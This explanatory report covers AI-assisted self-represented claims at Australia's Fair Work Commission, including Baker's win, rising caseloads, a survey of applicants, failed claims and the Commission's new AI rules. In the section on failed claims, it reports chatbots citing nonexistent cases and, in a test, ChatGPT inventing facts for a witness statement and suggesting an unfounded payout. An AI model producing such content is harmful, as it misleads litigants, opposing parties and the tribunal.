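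Baker's computing skill is the hardest factor to separate from the AI, because he used that skill to make the AI work better. His prediction about 2031 implies that most people do not yet have a set-up like his. The most valuable part of the set-up was probably the routine checking of references, which someone who only asks a chatbot to write a submission would not get. However, checking references takes more patience than technical knowledge. A person without Baker's background could look up each case on the Commission's website, although it would take far longer than it took his agents.

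AI probably did more to help Baker bring the case than to help him win it. He had strong facts and a favourable Full Bench decision, but without AI he would have needed a lawyer, or a great deal of spare time, to make use of them. One successful case has no comparison group, so it can't establish how much AI helped. A proper test would give many people the same documents, let only some of them use AI, and ask experienced commissioners to mark the submissions without knowing who had used it.

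### Was it the first win of its kind?

The Australian Financial Review described Baker's win as the first known success by a self-represented person using AI. It did not limit the claim to any country or region, and the claim is wrong when applied worldwide.

Lynn White, who had fallen behind on payments for a mobile home in Long Beach, California, had already overturned an eviction with the help of ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity. Marcus, a reporter for The Independent, writes that White lost the original case with a court-appointed lawyer. On appeal, White appeared without a lawyer and used AI to examine the judge's decisions, research case law and draft responses. The win also saved White tens of thousands of dollars in penalties, according to Tangermann in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*. White's two results are not a fair comparison of a lawyer with AI,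 because an appeal court considers different questions from a trial court.

In December 2025, eight months before Baker's win, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the United States Supreme Court issued an order in favour of Amr Abouelmagd, another self-represented litigant, in an international child custody dispute with his ex-wife. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reported that he had used ChatGPT to help write his many motions and objections. His win is weaker evidence of AI's ability than the name of the court suggests. The order looked like the justices' routine denials of long-shot emergency motions, and neither he nor his ex-wife had a lawyer. He had also taken advice from friends and court clerks.

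In South Korea, a man named Park won a civil suit after preparing it on his own with AI, and police dropped a related criminal allegation. Financial News (2026) reported in May that the AI had detected a misdated transcript in a lawyer's opinion letter, as well as missing dates and signatures in a contract. Park, like Baker, was pleased to have beaten a lawyer. The English win that HRD describes is less comparable, because the woman used Garfield, a specialised service for recovering unpaid money, rather than a general chatbot.

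Baker's win could still be the first known case in Australia, since none of these earlier wins was there. Paterson's description of it as the first publicised victory by an AI agent is harder to disprove than the newspaper's claim. White and Abouelmagd are reported to have used chatbots for advice and drafting, while Baker had agents that searched and checked rulings day after day. The line between chatbots and agents is not sharp, though, because ordinary chatbots can now search the web and carry out several steps by themselves.

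White's appeal is also relevant to Drew's view that AI produces excellent results only in expert hands. White won using two tools that anyone can open in a browser. The case suggests that a self-represented person can sometimes win without a set-up like Baker's, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because reporters have more reason to write about people like White than about the tenants who tried the same thing and were evicted.

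## How have other AI-assisted claims fared, and what rules has the Commission set?

While Baker was preparing his case, the Commission was receiving more applications than ever, many of them also written with AI. Its President, Justice Adam Hatcher, thinks generative AI is the main cause of the increase. Some of these claims failed for simple reasons that better drafting could not have fixed, such as a missed deadline. The Commission's new rules on AI took effect on 20 October 2026, too late to apply to Baker's case.

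### How fast the caseload grew

Most of the yearly figures below come from a talk Hatcher gave to Queensland lawyers in May 2026, which QLS Proctor reported in *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). Australian financial years run from July to June.

| Financial year | Applications to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Up to 2022–23 | About 30,000 to 31,000 a year, apart from part of the pandemic |
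| 2023–24 | 40,190 |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 |
| 2025–26 | 53,000 to 54,000 (forecast in May 2026) |

Press reports differ on whether the caseload has risen by 70 per cent in three years or was only expected to. Hatcher first gave the figure as a forecast, telling the Victorian Bar Association on 18 February 2026 that the workload would probably be up "over 70 percent" by the end of June, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He repeated the forecast on 24 March in *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026). On 24 August, after the financial year had ended, he said the workload had increased by more than 70 per cent, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026).

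The Fair Work Commission's own count fits this. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April, only 36 fewer than in the whole previous year. At that rate, the full year would come to about 52,800, 70 per cent more than 31,000.

Much of the growth is in unfair dismissal and general protections claims. In a general protections claim, a worker alleges that an employer acted against them for a prohibited reason, such as the worker's use of a workplace right. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent* compares recent numbers with the average of the previous three years. Unfair dismissal claims were up 41 per cent, general protections claims about a dismissal 62 per cent, and other general protections disputes 135 per cent. Hatcher pointed out that this comparison understates the change because two of those three years had set records.

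### Does AI explain the increase?

In February, Hatcher said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause of the rise in dismissal claims. His evidence is circumstantial. The number of claims used to follow the labour market, but over the past few years it stopped doing so. The Commission first suspected a delayed effect of the pandemic, but the rise went on too long for that. It did coincide with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the applications contained a lot of AI-generated language. Hatcher gave the example of a blue-collar worker whose form argued multiple grounds and referred to case law.

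There are other possible explanations. The reforms of 2023 and 2024 gave the Commission new kinds of dispute to decide, including disputes about the employee choice pathway, but unfair dismissal and general protections claims long predate them. Paid agents, whose work the Commission has been reviewing, may have brought in more clients. However, the number of people representing themselves has risen significantly, which suggests that agents are not the main cause.

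A rough calculation shows how strong Hatcher's claim is. The Commission was heading for about 22,000 more applications a year than before the rise. In its research, about 40 per cent of applicants said they had used AI. If that share held for all 53,000 applications, about 21,000 would involve AI. AI could then explain nearly the whole increase only if almost none of those people would have applied without it. That seems unlikely, since some would have complained about losing their job anyway and used a chatbot to fill in the form. AI is probably the largest single cause, particularly if its real use is well above 40 per cent, but the evidence does not show how much of the increase it caused.

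The Commission also faces pressures other than applications. Its General Manager, Murray Furlong, listed several major cases on pay and conditions, and about 1,400 preliminary rulings that a Federal Court decision had made necessary in general protections claims. The Commission's funding is also falling. Hatcher expected costs to exceed funding by about $15 million by 2027–28. The budget in 2024–25 was about $111 million.

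### How applicants use AI

The Commission hired Pivot, a consulting firm, in February 2026 to study the use of AI in unfair dismissal and general protections cases. According to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, Pivot held 18 interviews, surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (mostly employers), and ran workshops with Commission staff, legal advice services and small business representatives. The Commission told applicants in its *Privacy notice* (2026) that their survey was anonymous.

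About 40 per cent of the surveyed applicants had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. Of those, about 77 per cent used ChatGPT and about 60 per cent relied on free versions. Pivot described a range of users, from "GenAI-assisted" applicants, who cross-check the answers and ask the tool to argue against them, to "GenAI-dependent" applicants, who accept a fluent answer as correct. The dependent group was more likely to bring weak claims, expect large settlements and, in some instances, cite cases that do not exist. Baker, who paid for his tools and had agents check each reference, was in the GenAI-assisted group.

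Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) reports that Pivot also found AI was leading some people who could not claim unfair dismissal to bring general protections claims instead. Someone sacked after four months has usually not worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, but general protections have no minimum period of service. This shift is consistent with the faster growth in general protections claims. Some of these claims may still be good, such as one from a worker sacked after four months for complaining about unpaid wages.

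The widely repeated estimate that up to half of claims involve AI comes from an early version of this survey. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that the Commission gave a Senate committee a range of 40 to 50 per cent. It dates the hearing to June 2025, before the research began, but the programme for the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *2026–27 Budget estimates* (2026) lists the Commission for 2 June 2026. The lower figure is the share who admitted using AI. The upper figure appears to allow for people who used it but did not admit it, since Hatcher had said in May that the real figure was probably "a bit higher" than 40 per cent.

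Commission members gave a larger figure, reporting signs of AI in 50 to 75 per cent of the cases they had handled in the six months to March 2026. But they counted use by either side, including cases where only the employer had used AI. They also judged by style, so they may have missed careful users or wrongly suspected people who write formally.

Even if the 408 applicants were a random sample, the 40 per cent figure could be off by about five points either way by chance. People who answer a tribunal's survey may also differ from those who ignore it. More seriously, a single survey cannot show how many people would have applied without AI. The survey also covered only the two largest kinds of claim, so it gives no figure for disputes like Baker's.

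### Claims that failed

The best-documented failure is Sadnan Khan's unfair dismissal claim against the supermarket chain Aldi, which Dynamic Business describes in *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. An employee generally needs six months' service to bring such a claim, counted to the day the employer gives notice of dismissal. Khan started on 29 September 2025, and Aldi gave him notice on 26 March 2026, three days before he reached six months. His AI-drafted submissions counted his employment as continuing into April.

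Commission staff raised the problem within two days of receiving the claim. Shortly before the hearing, the member deciding the case wrote to Khan twice, quoted the law and warned him of "a very strong likelihood that your case will not win". Khan still filed more AI-drafted submissions on the same point. The Commission dismissed the claim, and on 19 August 2026, a week after Baker's win, it ordered Khan to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's legal costs. Parties ordinarily pay their own costs, but Khan had persisted after specific warnings. The Commission held that he was responsible for assessing whether he was eligible, regardless of how he had prepared his submissions.

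It is unclear whether the AI got the rule wrong or Khan asked it to argue for the later date. Either way, someone at the Commission had corrected him, and he preferred the submissions to that correction. Baker also faced a serious legal objection, but it was open to argument because nobody had ruled on it. The objection to Khan's claim depended on a date that neither he nor a barrister could change.

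Branden Deysel's claim had a similar fault. According to Shadow AI Watch, a less reliable source than the others here, Deysel used ChatGPT to draft and file a general protections claim against his former employer, Electra Lift Co. The time limit is 21 days from the dismissal, but he applied two and a half years late, and ChatGPT had not flagged the limit. The claim failed, but the employer and the Commission still had to spend time on it.

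The Commission has since reduced the work needed to deal with such claims. A member now sees a late general protections application at the start and may dismiss it without asking the employer to respond, according to Commission emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law (*FOI documents for release*).

Fabricated citations are a different problem, because they can appear in an otherwise sound claim. HRD mentions a recent unfair dismissal case in which the applicant's AI-generated legal citations were fake. The other side may search several databases before it can be confident that a cited case does not exist, even though the false reference took seconds to produce.

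AI can also invent facts. Hatcher tested this by telling ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and thought it was because of a complaint he had made a few years earlier. Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims* reports that in less than ten minutes ChatGPT produced an application and a witness statement containing a "substantially invented story". It also suggested that he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000. Unlike a false citation, which can be looked up, a plausible but invented account of a conversation with a manager may go unnoticed until someone questions the witness.

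### From the draft to the final rules

Hatcher described the problem in a presentation in February, and the Commission published draft rules on 24 March 2026. It invited comments until 10 April, received 28 submissions, and published the final version on 24 August, together with Pivot's research. The March draft, the Fair Work Commission's *Guidance Note* (2026), already contained the three main duties. The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) sets out the final rules, which require more in two places.

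| | Draft, March 2026 | Final version, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say in the document that you used generative AI | Also say how you used it |
| Accuracy and relevance | Check every detail, and say that you have | The same |
| Witness statements | The content must be true and come from the witness's own knowledge | It must also reflect the witness's own words |
| Links to cases | Compulsory for lawyers and paid agents | Compulsory for professional representatives, recommended for people representing themselves |

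The second duty requires that every case, law and article cited in a document exists and supports the point it is cited for, and that the facts and quotations are correct. The duties apply equally to employers. They do not cover someone who uses AI only to check spelling and grammar or to format a document.

The Commission is also changing its forms for individual disputes. Everyone, including people who did not use AI, will have to complete a section on AI and declare that they have checked the details. This will make it harder for people to claim later that they did not know the rules.

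If a party breaks the rules, the Commission may give the document less weight, ignore it, order the party to pay the other side's costs, or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false or misleading information is a crime with a maximum penalty of 12 months in prison, but an applicant who honestly overlooks a wrong citation would not commit it.

The final version includes penalties, but it is also encouraging about AI. Pivot found that applicants were more willing to disclose their use of AI if they believed it would not count against them, so alongside the rules, the Commission published advice on how to use the tools well. In the March draft, the Commission had already promised that disclosure would not change how it treated the merits of a document, provided the party followed the other requirements.

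### How the rules would apply to a case like Baker's

**Disclosure** would have been easy for Baker, who told the Commission that he had used ChatGPT extensively. Under the final rules, he would also have to explain in each document he lodged how he had used AI, such as having AI agents search for rulings, test the university's arguments and help draft the submissions. The duty would not have covered his notification, because it went to the university and not to the Commission.

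**Checking** would take more work under the March draft. Baker relied on his agents to track down citations, but the draft says a person cannot check a document by asking generative AI. They must look at reliable sources, such as the Commission's decisions database or the official text of the Act. Baker himself would therefore have to open each ruling he cited, though not all the hundreds that his agents searched.

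This would matter most for Baker's hurried reply to the university's late submission. He would also have to describe the rulings accurately. For instance, he could use May's case about flexible hours to argue by analogy about casual employment, but he could not cite it as a ruling on casuals.

The ban on checking with AI is stricter than the technology requires, since an AI agent may compare quotations with the original more reliably than a tired applicant. But the Commission cannot tell from a submission how good the party's AI was, and a rule that a person must do the checking is easier to explain and enforce.

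**Witness evidence** would need the most restraint in using AI. Baker knew his own teaching history and could have written his account of it without AI. A witness might say, "They asked me to teach the subject again each semester." A chatbot could rewrite this to fit the legal test, saying that the parties had a mutual expectation of continuing and indefinite work. That might be a fair argument in a submission, but it is not what the witness saw or heard, nor is it in the witness's own words. The March draft recommended against using AI to create any of the content of a witness statement.

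Paying for ChatGPT Pro might not help with the separate rule on private information. The draft names ChatGPT and Claude as public AI tools and makes no exception for paid subscriptions. It suggests removing names and other identifying details before using these tools. Baker could have done this with his emails, though it would have taken time.

### Will the rules work?

Commentators generally welcomed the rules but were unsure how they would work in practice (McNamara, 2026, *What does the FWC’s new AI guidance mean?*). The barrister Ian Neil made the most specific criticism the day after the rules took effect. He praised the duties but thought that checking a legal reference requires more familiarity with the source material than many applicants have (McNamara, 2026, *FWC’s guidance note forces applicants to ‘stand behind’ AI*).

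This is a problem because looking up a ruling is much easier than deciding whether paragraph 40 supports the argument. The people least able to decide that are also the most likely to have accepted the AI's answer.

The rules are better at dealing with bad documents than with bad claims. They would give the Commission a clear reason to disregard a submission full of invented cases. They probably would not have stopped Khan, who did not change his mind even when a Commission member explained the law to him. An applicant can also tick a box without checking anything. Hatcher himself said a cynic would expect AI to cope with the Commission's more demanding new forms.

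By early December 2026 the rules had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short a time to judge their effect on the number or quality of claims.

### Weighing the burden against the benefit

In March 2026 the Commission processed 57 per cent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 per cent. At the end of January its members had 45 per cent more cases waiting than a year earlier, and its staff had 55 per cent more. As a result, people with good claims wait longer, including those who used AI responsibly.

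Employers bear part of the cost because they have to answer a claim before they know whether it is serious. Bartier Perry, a law firm that writes for employers, complains in *Rise of AI slop Fair Work claims* that many AI-written claims look coherent but hide a weak case under padding. A small business without a lawyer may find it hard to tell a weak claim from a strong one, and may settle a weak one because defending it would cost more. HRD reports that employers increasingly use the same tools to reply.

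The benefit is harder to count because someone who learns from a chatbot that they have a good claim, and then settles it privately, does not appear in any published decision. Pivot found that AI can improve access to justice, and the March draft accepted that it can help self-represented people express themselves more clearly. The Law Council of Australia's *Guidance Note* (2026), a submission from the national body for lawyers, also recognised this benefit. Baker, for example, says he would not have brought his case without AI.

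Hatcher does not dispute the benefit, but argues that access to justice does not include help with cases that are "doomed to fail", because every hour spent on them takes time from better cases. He wants the Commission to be "more ruthless" with them, but distinguishes them from cases that have a realistic chance and may still lose. Khan's and Deysel's claims were doomed to fail, but Baker's had a realistic chance, even though a quick search would have found no earlier wins on the pathway.

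Early screening is therefore safest where the fault is a date or a missing period of service, which staff can check in minutes, and riskier where the law is new. The Commission is trying several forms of early intervention in general protections cases, including a pilot in which staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days. It also uses AI for office tasks and for the first assessment of enterprise agreements, but says it will not use generative AI to make decisions under the Fair Work Act, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*.
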